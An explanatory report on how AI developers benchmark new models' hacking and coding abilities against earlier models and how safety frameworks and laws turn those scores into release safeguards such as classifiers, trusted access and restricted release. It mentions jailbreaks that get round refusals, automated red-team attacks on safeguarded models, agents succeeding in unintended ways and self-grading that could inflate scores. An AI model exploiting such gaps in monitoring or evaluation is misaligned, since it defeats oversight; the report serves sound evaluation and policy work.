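# Testing a new AI model's coding and hacking ability against its predecessors to decide release safeguards

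## How a new model is tested against earlier ones before release

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to instructions. The companies that build the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, test each new model before release for abilities that people could misuse to do serious harm, such as hacking. In much of this testing, the company runs the new model and its predecessor on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The difference in scores helps it decide who may use the new model and which requests to block. It publishes the results alongside the model in a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

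The tests have become harder as the models have improved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models from several companies, has changed its tests since 2023. It started by asking a chatbot questions, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks (hacking exercises in which success means retrieving a hidden string) and later to simulated attacks with many steps. Models now take most of these tests as agents, which means they run commands, read the results and try again, sometimes for hours. The outcome therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

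### One test from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, includes a test on the Firefox web browser that has all the usual stages. Anthropic gave the model crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn one of them into an exploit, a working program or input that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, a model that is better at hacking and is not available to the general public.

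The company first chooses which version of the new model to test. Training produces many snapshots, and for its most serious risk assessments Anthropic tests several of them, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Outside testers often have to test earlier versions; the AI Security Institute, for example, received early snapshots of Opus 5. The version of the older model used for comparison can also change. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the scores for older models come from recent snapshots of those models, and OpenAI warns that they may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

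A model that refuses a hacking task scores zero on it, even if it could have completed it, so better safety training would look like a loss of skill unless testers accounted for refusals. Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for the Firefox test. Another option is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. OpenAI sometimes tests the ordinary model and counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper bound on ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this adjustment raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 63.33% to 90.00%.

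The testers next place the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. For the Firefox test, this was an isolated container holding the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox and other defences of a real browser. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A clean comparison therefore uses the same harness for every model. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported one benchmark on which every model had the same harness and 300 turns per attempt. On a second benchmark, each model ran in the harness its developer recommends. That is arguably fairer to each model, but part of any gap between models may then come from differences in their harnesses.

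The 300-turn limit is one kind of budget. Others limit time or the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute gave Opus 5 a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks and still thought that a higher limit would probably have improved the results. Computing resources also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least resources. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because more time or better prompting might improve them.

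Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers repeat each task. Anthropic ran five trials on each of 50 crash categories, 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. A full exploit scored 1.0, control of the processor's registers scored 0.5, and anything less scored 0.

A program can check a result like that. Other results need a human or a second model as judge, because an agent may reach the goal in a way the testers did not intend. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of known flaws, Cheng and colleagues counted 226 successes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, only 157 of which used the flaw the task specified. When Anthropic ran ExploitGym on Opus 5, Opus 5 also judged its own exploits. Experts had audited sample runs to validate the method, but a lenient model could still inflate its own count.

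Last, the company sets the scores side by side. These are the Firefox results:

| Model | Full exploits in 250 trials | Trials with at least partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (predecessor) | 22 (8.8%) | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |

Opus 5 wrote about six times as many working exploits as its predecessor but fell well short of Mythos 5. Anthropic had supplied the crashes and removed several defences, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148, so the 52.4% figure doesn't measure how often Opus 5 could break into people's browsers.

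There is no common standard for these choices. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still collecting comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Success at the first attempt and within several

Companies report the results of repeated trials in more than one way. The most common measure, pass@1, is the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt. Testers usually estimate it by averaging over several trials. Pass@k is the chance that the model solves the task at least once in k attempts.

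Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 30%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that four all fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so its pass@4, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 76%. The chance that all four succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^4, is below 1%.

Which measure of success matters depends on the attacker's situation. Someone with a private copy of the target software can try repeatedly and needs only one success. An attacker may get only one chance against a live target, so Cheng and colleagues note that reliability is often critical in exploits that people buy and sell. OpenAI uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, partly because repeated attempts could set off a defender's alarms.

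The choice of metric can change how much a new model seems to improve on its predecessor. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ten long hacking scenarios. In the results that OpenAI published, Astra solved nine scenarios at least once, 50% more than Sol's six. But Astra's average success rate per attempt was 59%, more than double Sol's 27%.

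### Finding flaws, exploiting them and carrying out an attack

"Hacking ability" covers at least three skills, and a model can be good at one and mediocre at another.

Vulnerability discovery means finding a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) distinguishes zero-days, which the software's maintainers do not know about, from N-days, which are public but which some users have not yet patched. In a typical discovery test, the model receives source code and must produce an input that makes the program fail. Defenders need this skill as much as attackers do, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

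Exploit development starts after someone finds a bug. A crash shows that a bug exists and that an input can reach it, but most crashes only let an attacker stop the program. The exploit writer has to turn the crash into a "primitive", a reliable way to do one small thing, such as read or overwrite a chosen piece of memory. The writer then combines primitives until the attacker can run any code on the target. Modern software has defences at each of these steps. ExploitBench, a benchmark built on flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, gives credit for 16 separate capabilities along the way.

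In a multi-step attack, the attacker breaks into one machine, steals passwords, moves to the next and recovers from mistakes until it reaches a final goal, such as copying a company's data. Testers measure a model's ability to carry out such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. The planted weaknesses include outdated software and reused passwords, so individual steps may be easy, but planning the whole attack and persisting through it is difficult.

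Opus 5 matched the older, stronger Mythos 5 at finding flaws and at crossing a network, but lagged at turning flaws into working attacks. In another Anthropic test, Opus 5 searched open-source programs for flaws and tried to exploit the ones it found. It made at least some progress on 79.4% of targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but took full control of the program on only 4 targets, while Mythos 5 did so on 13. Opus 5 completed the network range, "The Last Ones", in 8 of 10 attempts, which the Institute judged comparable to Mythos 5. The range result is limited because the network was small, no human defenders responded, and the Institute had given the model a foothold inside it.

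### Why companies test coding alongside hacking

A programmer repairing a bug in unfamiliar software reads the code, builds the program, reproduces the failure and works out its cause. Someone looking for a flaw to exploit takes nearly all the same steps, differing only at the end. An agent that gets better at long programming tasks should therefore get better at hacking too, whether or not its developer wants it to.

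Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and concludes that its skill at them probably comes from general improvement. Some of the model's largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in programming as an agent, and it also wrote far more exploits. Anthropic gave the same explanation for Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model from June 2026. The DeepLearning.AI news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

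This is an inference from what Anthropic left out of the training, and a controlled experiment would be stronger evidence. The training data does include public web text, which presumably contains many security write-ups. Even so, a company cannot assume that a model is harmless just because nobody set out to train it to hack, and a jump in coding scores is a reason to examine the hacking tests more closely.

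Coding benchmarks are easy to grade. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent real bug reports from popular Python projects, then runs each project's own tests. A solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. But a coding score can't replace a hacking score. Opus 5 equalled or beat Mythos 5 on some general benchmarks but was much worse at writing exploits. Companies also measure coding to see whether a model could automate AI research itself, a risk with its own thresholds.

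### Stronger than the last model, or past a danger level

Comparing a new model with an earlier one can help a company judge which is stronger. The company also needs to judge whether the new model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards.

A new model's safeguards often follow directly from how it compares with earlier models. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 far less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, and also less capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of the two Opus models. Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and in places close to Mythos 5, so Anthropic modelled its safeguards on those of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with heavy blocking. This method is quick and reasonably consistent, but it carries over any mistake in the original assessment, because a model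 that matches its predecessor is only as safe to release as the predecessor was.

A model can be more capable than its predecessor without reaching a higher risk level. GPT-5.6 Sol was a better hacker than GPT-5.5, and in one case turned a memory flaw into a usable building block for an exploit where GPT-5.5 had only caused a crash. Yet OpenAI kept Sol below "Critical", the top level in its framework, which broadly means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Sol had searched for such flaws in widely used, hardened software and had not produced a functional exploit of critical severity. Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model, Astra, was significantly stronger than Sol and met the Critical threshold.

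When testers judge a model's ability in absolute terms, one well-documented success against a hardened target shows that the ability exists, but a failure may only mean that they gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. While OpenAI was still testing Astra, its wording reflected this difficulty: "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

In practice, companies use comparisons between models to judge what a new model can do in absolute terms. OpenAI did not repeat the full search for critical exploits with Terra and Luna, the two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family. Both scored below Sol on simpler hacking tests, so OpenAI reasoned that they would also fail at anything Sol could not do. This is sensible as long as the simpler tests rank models in the same order as the harder ones would, and Opus 5's uneven profile is a reason not to assume this.

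### The safeguards a company can choose from

The mildest safeguard is to make the model available to everyone but train it to refuse harmful requests. This requires no extra systems, but users can sometimes get around the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them. Companies therefore add classifiers, separate systems that monitor the conversation. Anthropic's classifiers for hacking work in two stages. A small probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A second language model then checks whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block the conversation. Such classifiers still miss some harmful material. OpenAI's combined system caught 80.6% of the risky cyber material in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

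A company can refuse a flagged request or fall back to an older, less capable model to answer it. SC Media reported that some cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead. Companies also monitor accounts over time, because a series of innocent-looking questions can add up to an attack. They may restrict or ban users who ask such a series.

This blocking also affects defenders. Trusted access programmes are meant to help them by giving a model with fewer blocks to security professionals who prove who they are and what they work on. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program.

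More drastic steps limit who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation instead of releasing it generally. A company can also hold a model back until its protections are ready, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. None of these measures helps if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or if the model takes harmful actions inside the company. For Astra, OpenAI added encryption and tighter access controls around the weights, and monitoring of internal use that can alert staff to stop a task.

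Once a company has chosen its safeguards, it tests the model again with them turned back on. For Opus 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the protected model to get help with tasks such as building ransomware. The attacker's success rate was very low. Anthropic also tailored the blocks to particular skills. Opus 5 may search source code for flaws, which mostly helps the code's maintainers, but its classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, where the person asking is more likely to be an attacker.

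## Company frameworks and laws that turn test results into release conditions

A test score restricts a model's release only when a rule attaches a consequence to it, and AI companies write most of these rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a published safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers that now have such a policy, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Regulators in the European Union and California have since built on these documents, so some of the promises in them now have legal force.

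### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at Critical opens a new route with no precedent. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so most ordinary cybercrime falls well below it. For hacking, the thresholds are:

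| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened (well-defended) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits of every severity; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
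| Before public release | Safeguards against misuse that meet OpenAI's High standard | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| During development | Security controls at the High standard, plus safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use | Safeguards as for release, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified standards for this level |

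OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the Framework covers and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive" such as an expert hacking exercise. A second report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

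The scores alone do not determine the outcome. The group makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers how sound the tests were, so in principle it can set aside the result of a flawed test.

OpenAI has treated doubt about a model's capability level as enough reason to apply controls. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026 while Astra's level was still uncertain, announced a pause in internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

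The Framework gave OpenAI less guidance on what to do next. Its entry for Critical names no particular safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a plan, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical using the 2025 definition. It had therefore worked out much of what the level requires while already handling a model that might have reached it. OpenAI has since described parts of a fuller approach. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) continues.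 In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage, from isolated environments during research to protections against misuse after release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, and sorts hacking ability into three tiers. A Tier 1 model helps with known methods of attack. Tier 2 is close to the High level in the Preparedness Framework, but adds that the model substantially strengthens small organisations. The definition of Tier 3 matches that of Critical almost word for word. However, the bar for harm is much lower than in the Preparedness Framework, and includes a single incident that the model materially contributes to and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

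### Anthropic's legal framework and its voluntary one

Anthropic also keeps two documents, but divides the content between them differently. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy regulators, describes how the company assesses hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

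The compliance framework sorts models into tiers for each risk, with Tier 2 above Tier 1. A test result in a tier's range does not automatically put a model in that tier. In 2026, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the Tier 2 range for manipulation risk on a test of political influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the model was trying to influence simulated people.

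Versions of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from 2024 and 2025 listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate further and set no formal threshold for it. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the chapter on the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that the model itself acts against human interests. Hacking still has a separate chapter. Outsiders can therefore learn little from Anthropic's best-known safety policy about how much hacking ability would lead the company to restrict a model. That decision depends on the compliance framework and on Anthropic's judgement of each new model.

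### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the level for hacking is Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

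Google also sets an alert threshold below the critical level. It runs "early warning" tests at intervals, and a model crosses the threshold when its results suggest that it, or a somewhat improved version, could reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google then examines the model more closely and prepares its response. If a model reaches the critical level, Google can make it generally available only after an internal governance body accepts a written case that the safeguards are adequate.

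The gap between the thresholds gives Google time to build protections before it needs them. OpenAI has no separate alert level, but it commits to starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

### When a new model needs a full assessment

Companies release models too often to repeat every expensive test for each one. They need a rule for deciding when they can reuse work done for an earlier model, and such rules depend on comparing the new model with the earlier one.

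OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to a new release if the model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" gain in ability. OpenAI may also make new models from one it has already placed below High, through distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), further training or compression. These ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think that their abilities have jumped. The weakness of this rule is that noticing an unexpected jump requires at least some testing of the new model.

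Anthropic used to have a more numerical rule. Under versions of its policy from 2024 and 2025, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this description in either of two ways:

- On automated tests in risky areas, it showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.
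- Six months' worth of further training and better techniques for drawing out the model's abilities had accumulated since the last full assessment.

Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed, which was not necessarily the last one it had released, so small increases added up. If two releases in a row each doubled effective compute, the first would not need an assessment, but the second would, because it would have four times the effective compute of the last assessed model. The six-month limit covered cases where people had learned to get much more out of a model that had barely changed.

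This trigger was appealing because an outsider could understand it and, in principle, check it. But the multiple measured general progress, so a fourfold gain might bring a large improvement in exploit writing or none.

Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now built around Risk Reports, which present the company's case about the dangers of its models as a whole. When Anthropic releases a new model, it explains in the system card how that model changes the analysis in the latest report. Anthropic now asks whether a new model undermines an argument it has already made, rather than whether the model is enough of an advance to need full testing.

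This approach can pick up changes that no measure of ability would show. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against human interests from very low to low. Incidents during hacking tests of its models had made it less certain. However, an outsider would find it much harder to prove that Anthropic had skipped an assessment under the new system than under a numerical rule.

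### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

An EU regulatory document includes the comparison with an earlier model. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to send its safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

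The Code, published in July 2025, lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for biological weapons and fail for hacking. It must start from a suitable reference model:

- The model was on the market before the Code came out, or has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result.
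- The company knows enough about how the model works and what protects it. The Code presumes this for the company's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must also meet three conditions. First, after looking for risks again, the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. Second, on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run, every score must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the company must know of no difference in the model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk.

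Suppose a company has fully assessed model A and found its hacking risk acceptable. It now wants to release model B, a cheaper model distilled from A, with the same classifiers and access limits. In the same harness, A solves 80% of capture-the-flag tasks and B solves 74%. In a discovery test, A finds 40% of the planted flaws and B finds 35%. Both turn 12% of known flaws into working exploits. The company has looked for new ways B could help an attacker and found none, so B qualifies.

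If B's exploit score were 18%, B would fail even though it is worse at everything else, because the Code does not allow averaging across skills. B would also fail with its original scores if the company decided to let anyone download its weights. Users could then remove the trained refusals and run the model without classifiers or account monitoring, so the same ability would carry more risk.

Signatories must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, but they can skip this for any risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI also relies on the rule when it decides, every six months, whether to update the report it files on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The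 company in the example would still have to examine B for new risks, run the benchmarks and file a report.

The rule suits small, cheap versions of a model that a company has already studied. It does not ease requirements for the models that matter most for hacking, because a flagship that beats its predecessor on any relevant benchmark by more than a negligible margin fails the second condition. It also depends on benchmarks hard enough to reveal differences between models. If A and B both score 99% on an easy test, B meets the condition as worded, but the scores are weak evidence that B is no more capable than A.

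### What California requires companies to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law does not set a limit on a model's hacking ability.

Before deploying a powerful new model, a developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and the steps it took to follow its framework. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and give the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments of models they use only internally. This last duty covers internal use that a system card may address too late, since staff can use a model for weeks before its public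 release.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine is also small for a company of this size, so publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

Anthropic argued that the law prevents companies from quietly dropping their commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. It wants a similar national law. In June 2026 it proposed binding duties for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). It added that a threshold based on ability might later make more sense than one based on computation, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

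### What outside assessors may check

Under the California law, a company's transparency report must say to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the company does not have to use any. The European Code requires outside evaluators to test the model unless the exemption for similarly safe models applies or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time.

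The companies' own policies leave them more choice. OpenAI commits to independent testing of a model's abilities if it decides that a release warrants it and if such testing is "available and feasible". It sets similar conditions for outside tests of its safeguards, though it is more likely to seek these for models above its High capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts to assess the evidence, and their opinion is one of several inputs.

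Outside evaluators test versions of Anthropic's models with and without training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says their findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions, although it ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also provides for outside review of Risk Reports and sets rules for how Anthropic selects the reviewers, what access they get and what they should cover.

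Testing a model is a different job from reviewing its risk report. An evaluator with access to the model can confirm, for example, that it breaks into a simulated network in eight out of ten attempts. To check whether a general release is justified given that result, a reviewer also needs to see the company's argument and supporting evidence, including anything left out of the public report.

### Vague thresholds and companies judging themselves

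Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework, as it stood in 2025, on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible with existing practices.

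Much of their criticism concerns wording. Companies describe the risks they will accept with terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions, and none of the twelve scored above 25% on defining its tolerance for risk. OpenAI's cyber thresholds have the same problem. The company does not say how many systems count as "many", or how good a target's defences must be before it is "hardened", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same exploit showed that the model had reached Critical.

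The other complaint is that companies judge themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks earned no credit for internal audit. Promises about drastic steps, such as pausing development, often included phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some companies also measure their risk against that of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. One such clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

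These scores measure what the companies promised in writing, and the companies may do more or less than they promised. Some of the documents have since changed, and Anthropic's policy has changed the most.

The companies defend flexible wording on practical grounds. Anthropic argues that rules should not lock in technical methods that may soon stop making sense, and that standards should adapt as a consensus forms. OpenAI leaves room for judgement partly because a test can be flawed. Events have supported them on this point. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, its tests for High hacking ability, because models had saturated them. If OpenAI had defined its levels by scores on those tests, it could no longer have distinguished Sol from Astra, whereas the verbal definition of Critical still applied.

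That is a good reason to define a threshold in words, but not a reason for the company to decide whether a model has crossed it. An outside body could apply the same words to the same evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have a stronger argument for keeping the decision, which is that they know their models best and hold details of unpatched flaws that they cannot safely publish. But they could show those details in confidence to an assessor and agree in advance to accept its verdict.

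## OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5: rising hacking scores and the first High rating

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag hacking tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76% that November. Between February and April 2026, OpenAI rated three models High for cybersecurity, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse before release.

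### What the rise from 27% to 76% measured

The tasks came from public hacking challenges. OpenAI used more than 100 of them for GPT-5, including attacks on web applications, reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program works) and code-breaking. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Collegiate and professional tasks had to require at least two exploitation steps and could not be solvable by copying a textbook example. The 76% score is for professional tasks. The 27% score presumably is too, though OpenAI's December post doesn't give a level for it.

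OpenAI gave each model a Linux machine with hacking tools, ran every task 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in only 10% of attempts has a pass@12 of about 72% on it, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% does not mean that it succeeded in three-quarters of its attempts.

The number of attempts and the metric were the same for both models, but the working conditions differed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the company's first model trained to use compaction, which means it condenses its earlier work and carries on when its context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up. OpenAI let it use up to ten context windows. Hacking produces long command outputs that fill a window quickly, and OpenAI named the ability to work for longer as one of the main causes of the higher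 scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) also linked the rise to longer autonomous work, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

Attackers could use compaction too, so the gain matters in practice, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had better hacking skills than GPT-5 over the same stretch of work. Irregular, the outside testing company, did not make full use of compaction and found the new model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular used different tasks from OpenAI, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that much of the rise came from the model's ability to work for longer.

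The starting point was also low. GPT-5 did no better on capture-the-flag tasks than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the security company XBOW (2025) read OpenAI's chart as putting GPT-5 slightly behind. Measured from o3, the increase would have been a little smaller. Results on OpenAI's cyber range also improved. GPT-5 solved none of five scenarios without hints, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of eight. OpenAI gave partial credit for a seventh, which the model solved through an unintended misconfiguration.

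### Planning as though every model could reach High

OpenAI still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. Its capture-the-flag score fell short of the company's threshold, and on CVE-Bench the model made occasional mistakes that OpenAI considered incompatible with large-scale attacks. The Safety Advisory Group agreed with the rating but recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards.

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels". The main argument for doing this is that safeguards take time to build. The published score had nearly tripled in three months, and OpenAI later said its first set of High safeguards had taken months of work. If it had waited for a model to cross the threshold, it might have had to choose between delaying that model and releasing it without protection. The December plan included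 monitoring that could block answers or send requests to a weaker model, hired experts to attack the safeguards, a trusted access programme, and an advisory council of people who defend computer systems.

This decision was about preparation, and OpenAI did not automatically rate new models High. It described its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but rated it below the High threshold.

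### GPT-5.3-Codex: passing the tests without proving the ability

The first High rating came on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs each skill with a test:

- **Finding and exploiting flaws:** professional capture-the-flag tasks, scored as before.
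- **Consistency:** CVE-Bench, with 34 web-application challenges and three attempts at each. The model saw neither the source code nor a description of the flaw.
- **Carrying out a whole attack:** the Cyber Range, by then 15 scenarios. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass.

The table shows results for this model, two earlier models and the next two. The Irregular rows give average success rates, except the row for CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios.

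| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range | 47% | 53% | 80% | 73% | 93% |
| CVE-Bench | below GPT-5.4 | 87% | 90% | 86% | slightly above earlier models |
| Irregular: network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% | 73% | 92% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% | 48% | 54% |
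| CyScenarioBench scenarios solved | 1 | not reported | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| OpenAI's cyber rating | below High | below High | High | High | High |

Of OpenAI's three tests, only the Cyber Range showed a large gain over GPT-5.2-Codex, from 8 scenarios to 12. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex detected that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used the results to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses. The capture-the-flag score did not change, and the CVE-Bench score rose by about 3 successes in 102 attempts. Irregular's results were mixed, and GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's skill categories. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the two older models in its own harness, which may account for some of the difference.

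GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI calls these "canary thresholds", meaning early warnings. It considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the simulated networks have less clutter than real ones and no defenders who might interrupt the attack. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High abilities, but it gave the High rating because, after these results, it could not rule them out.

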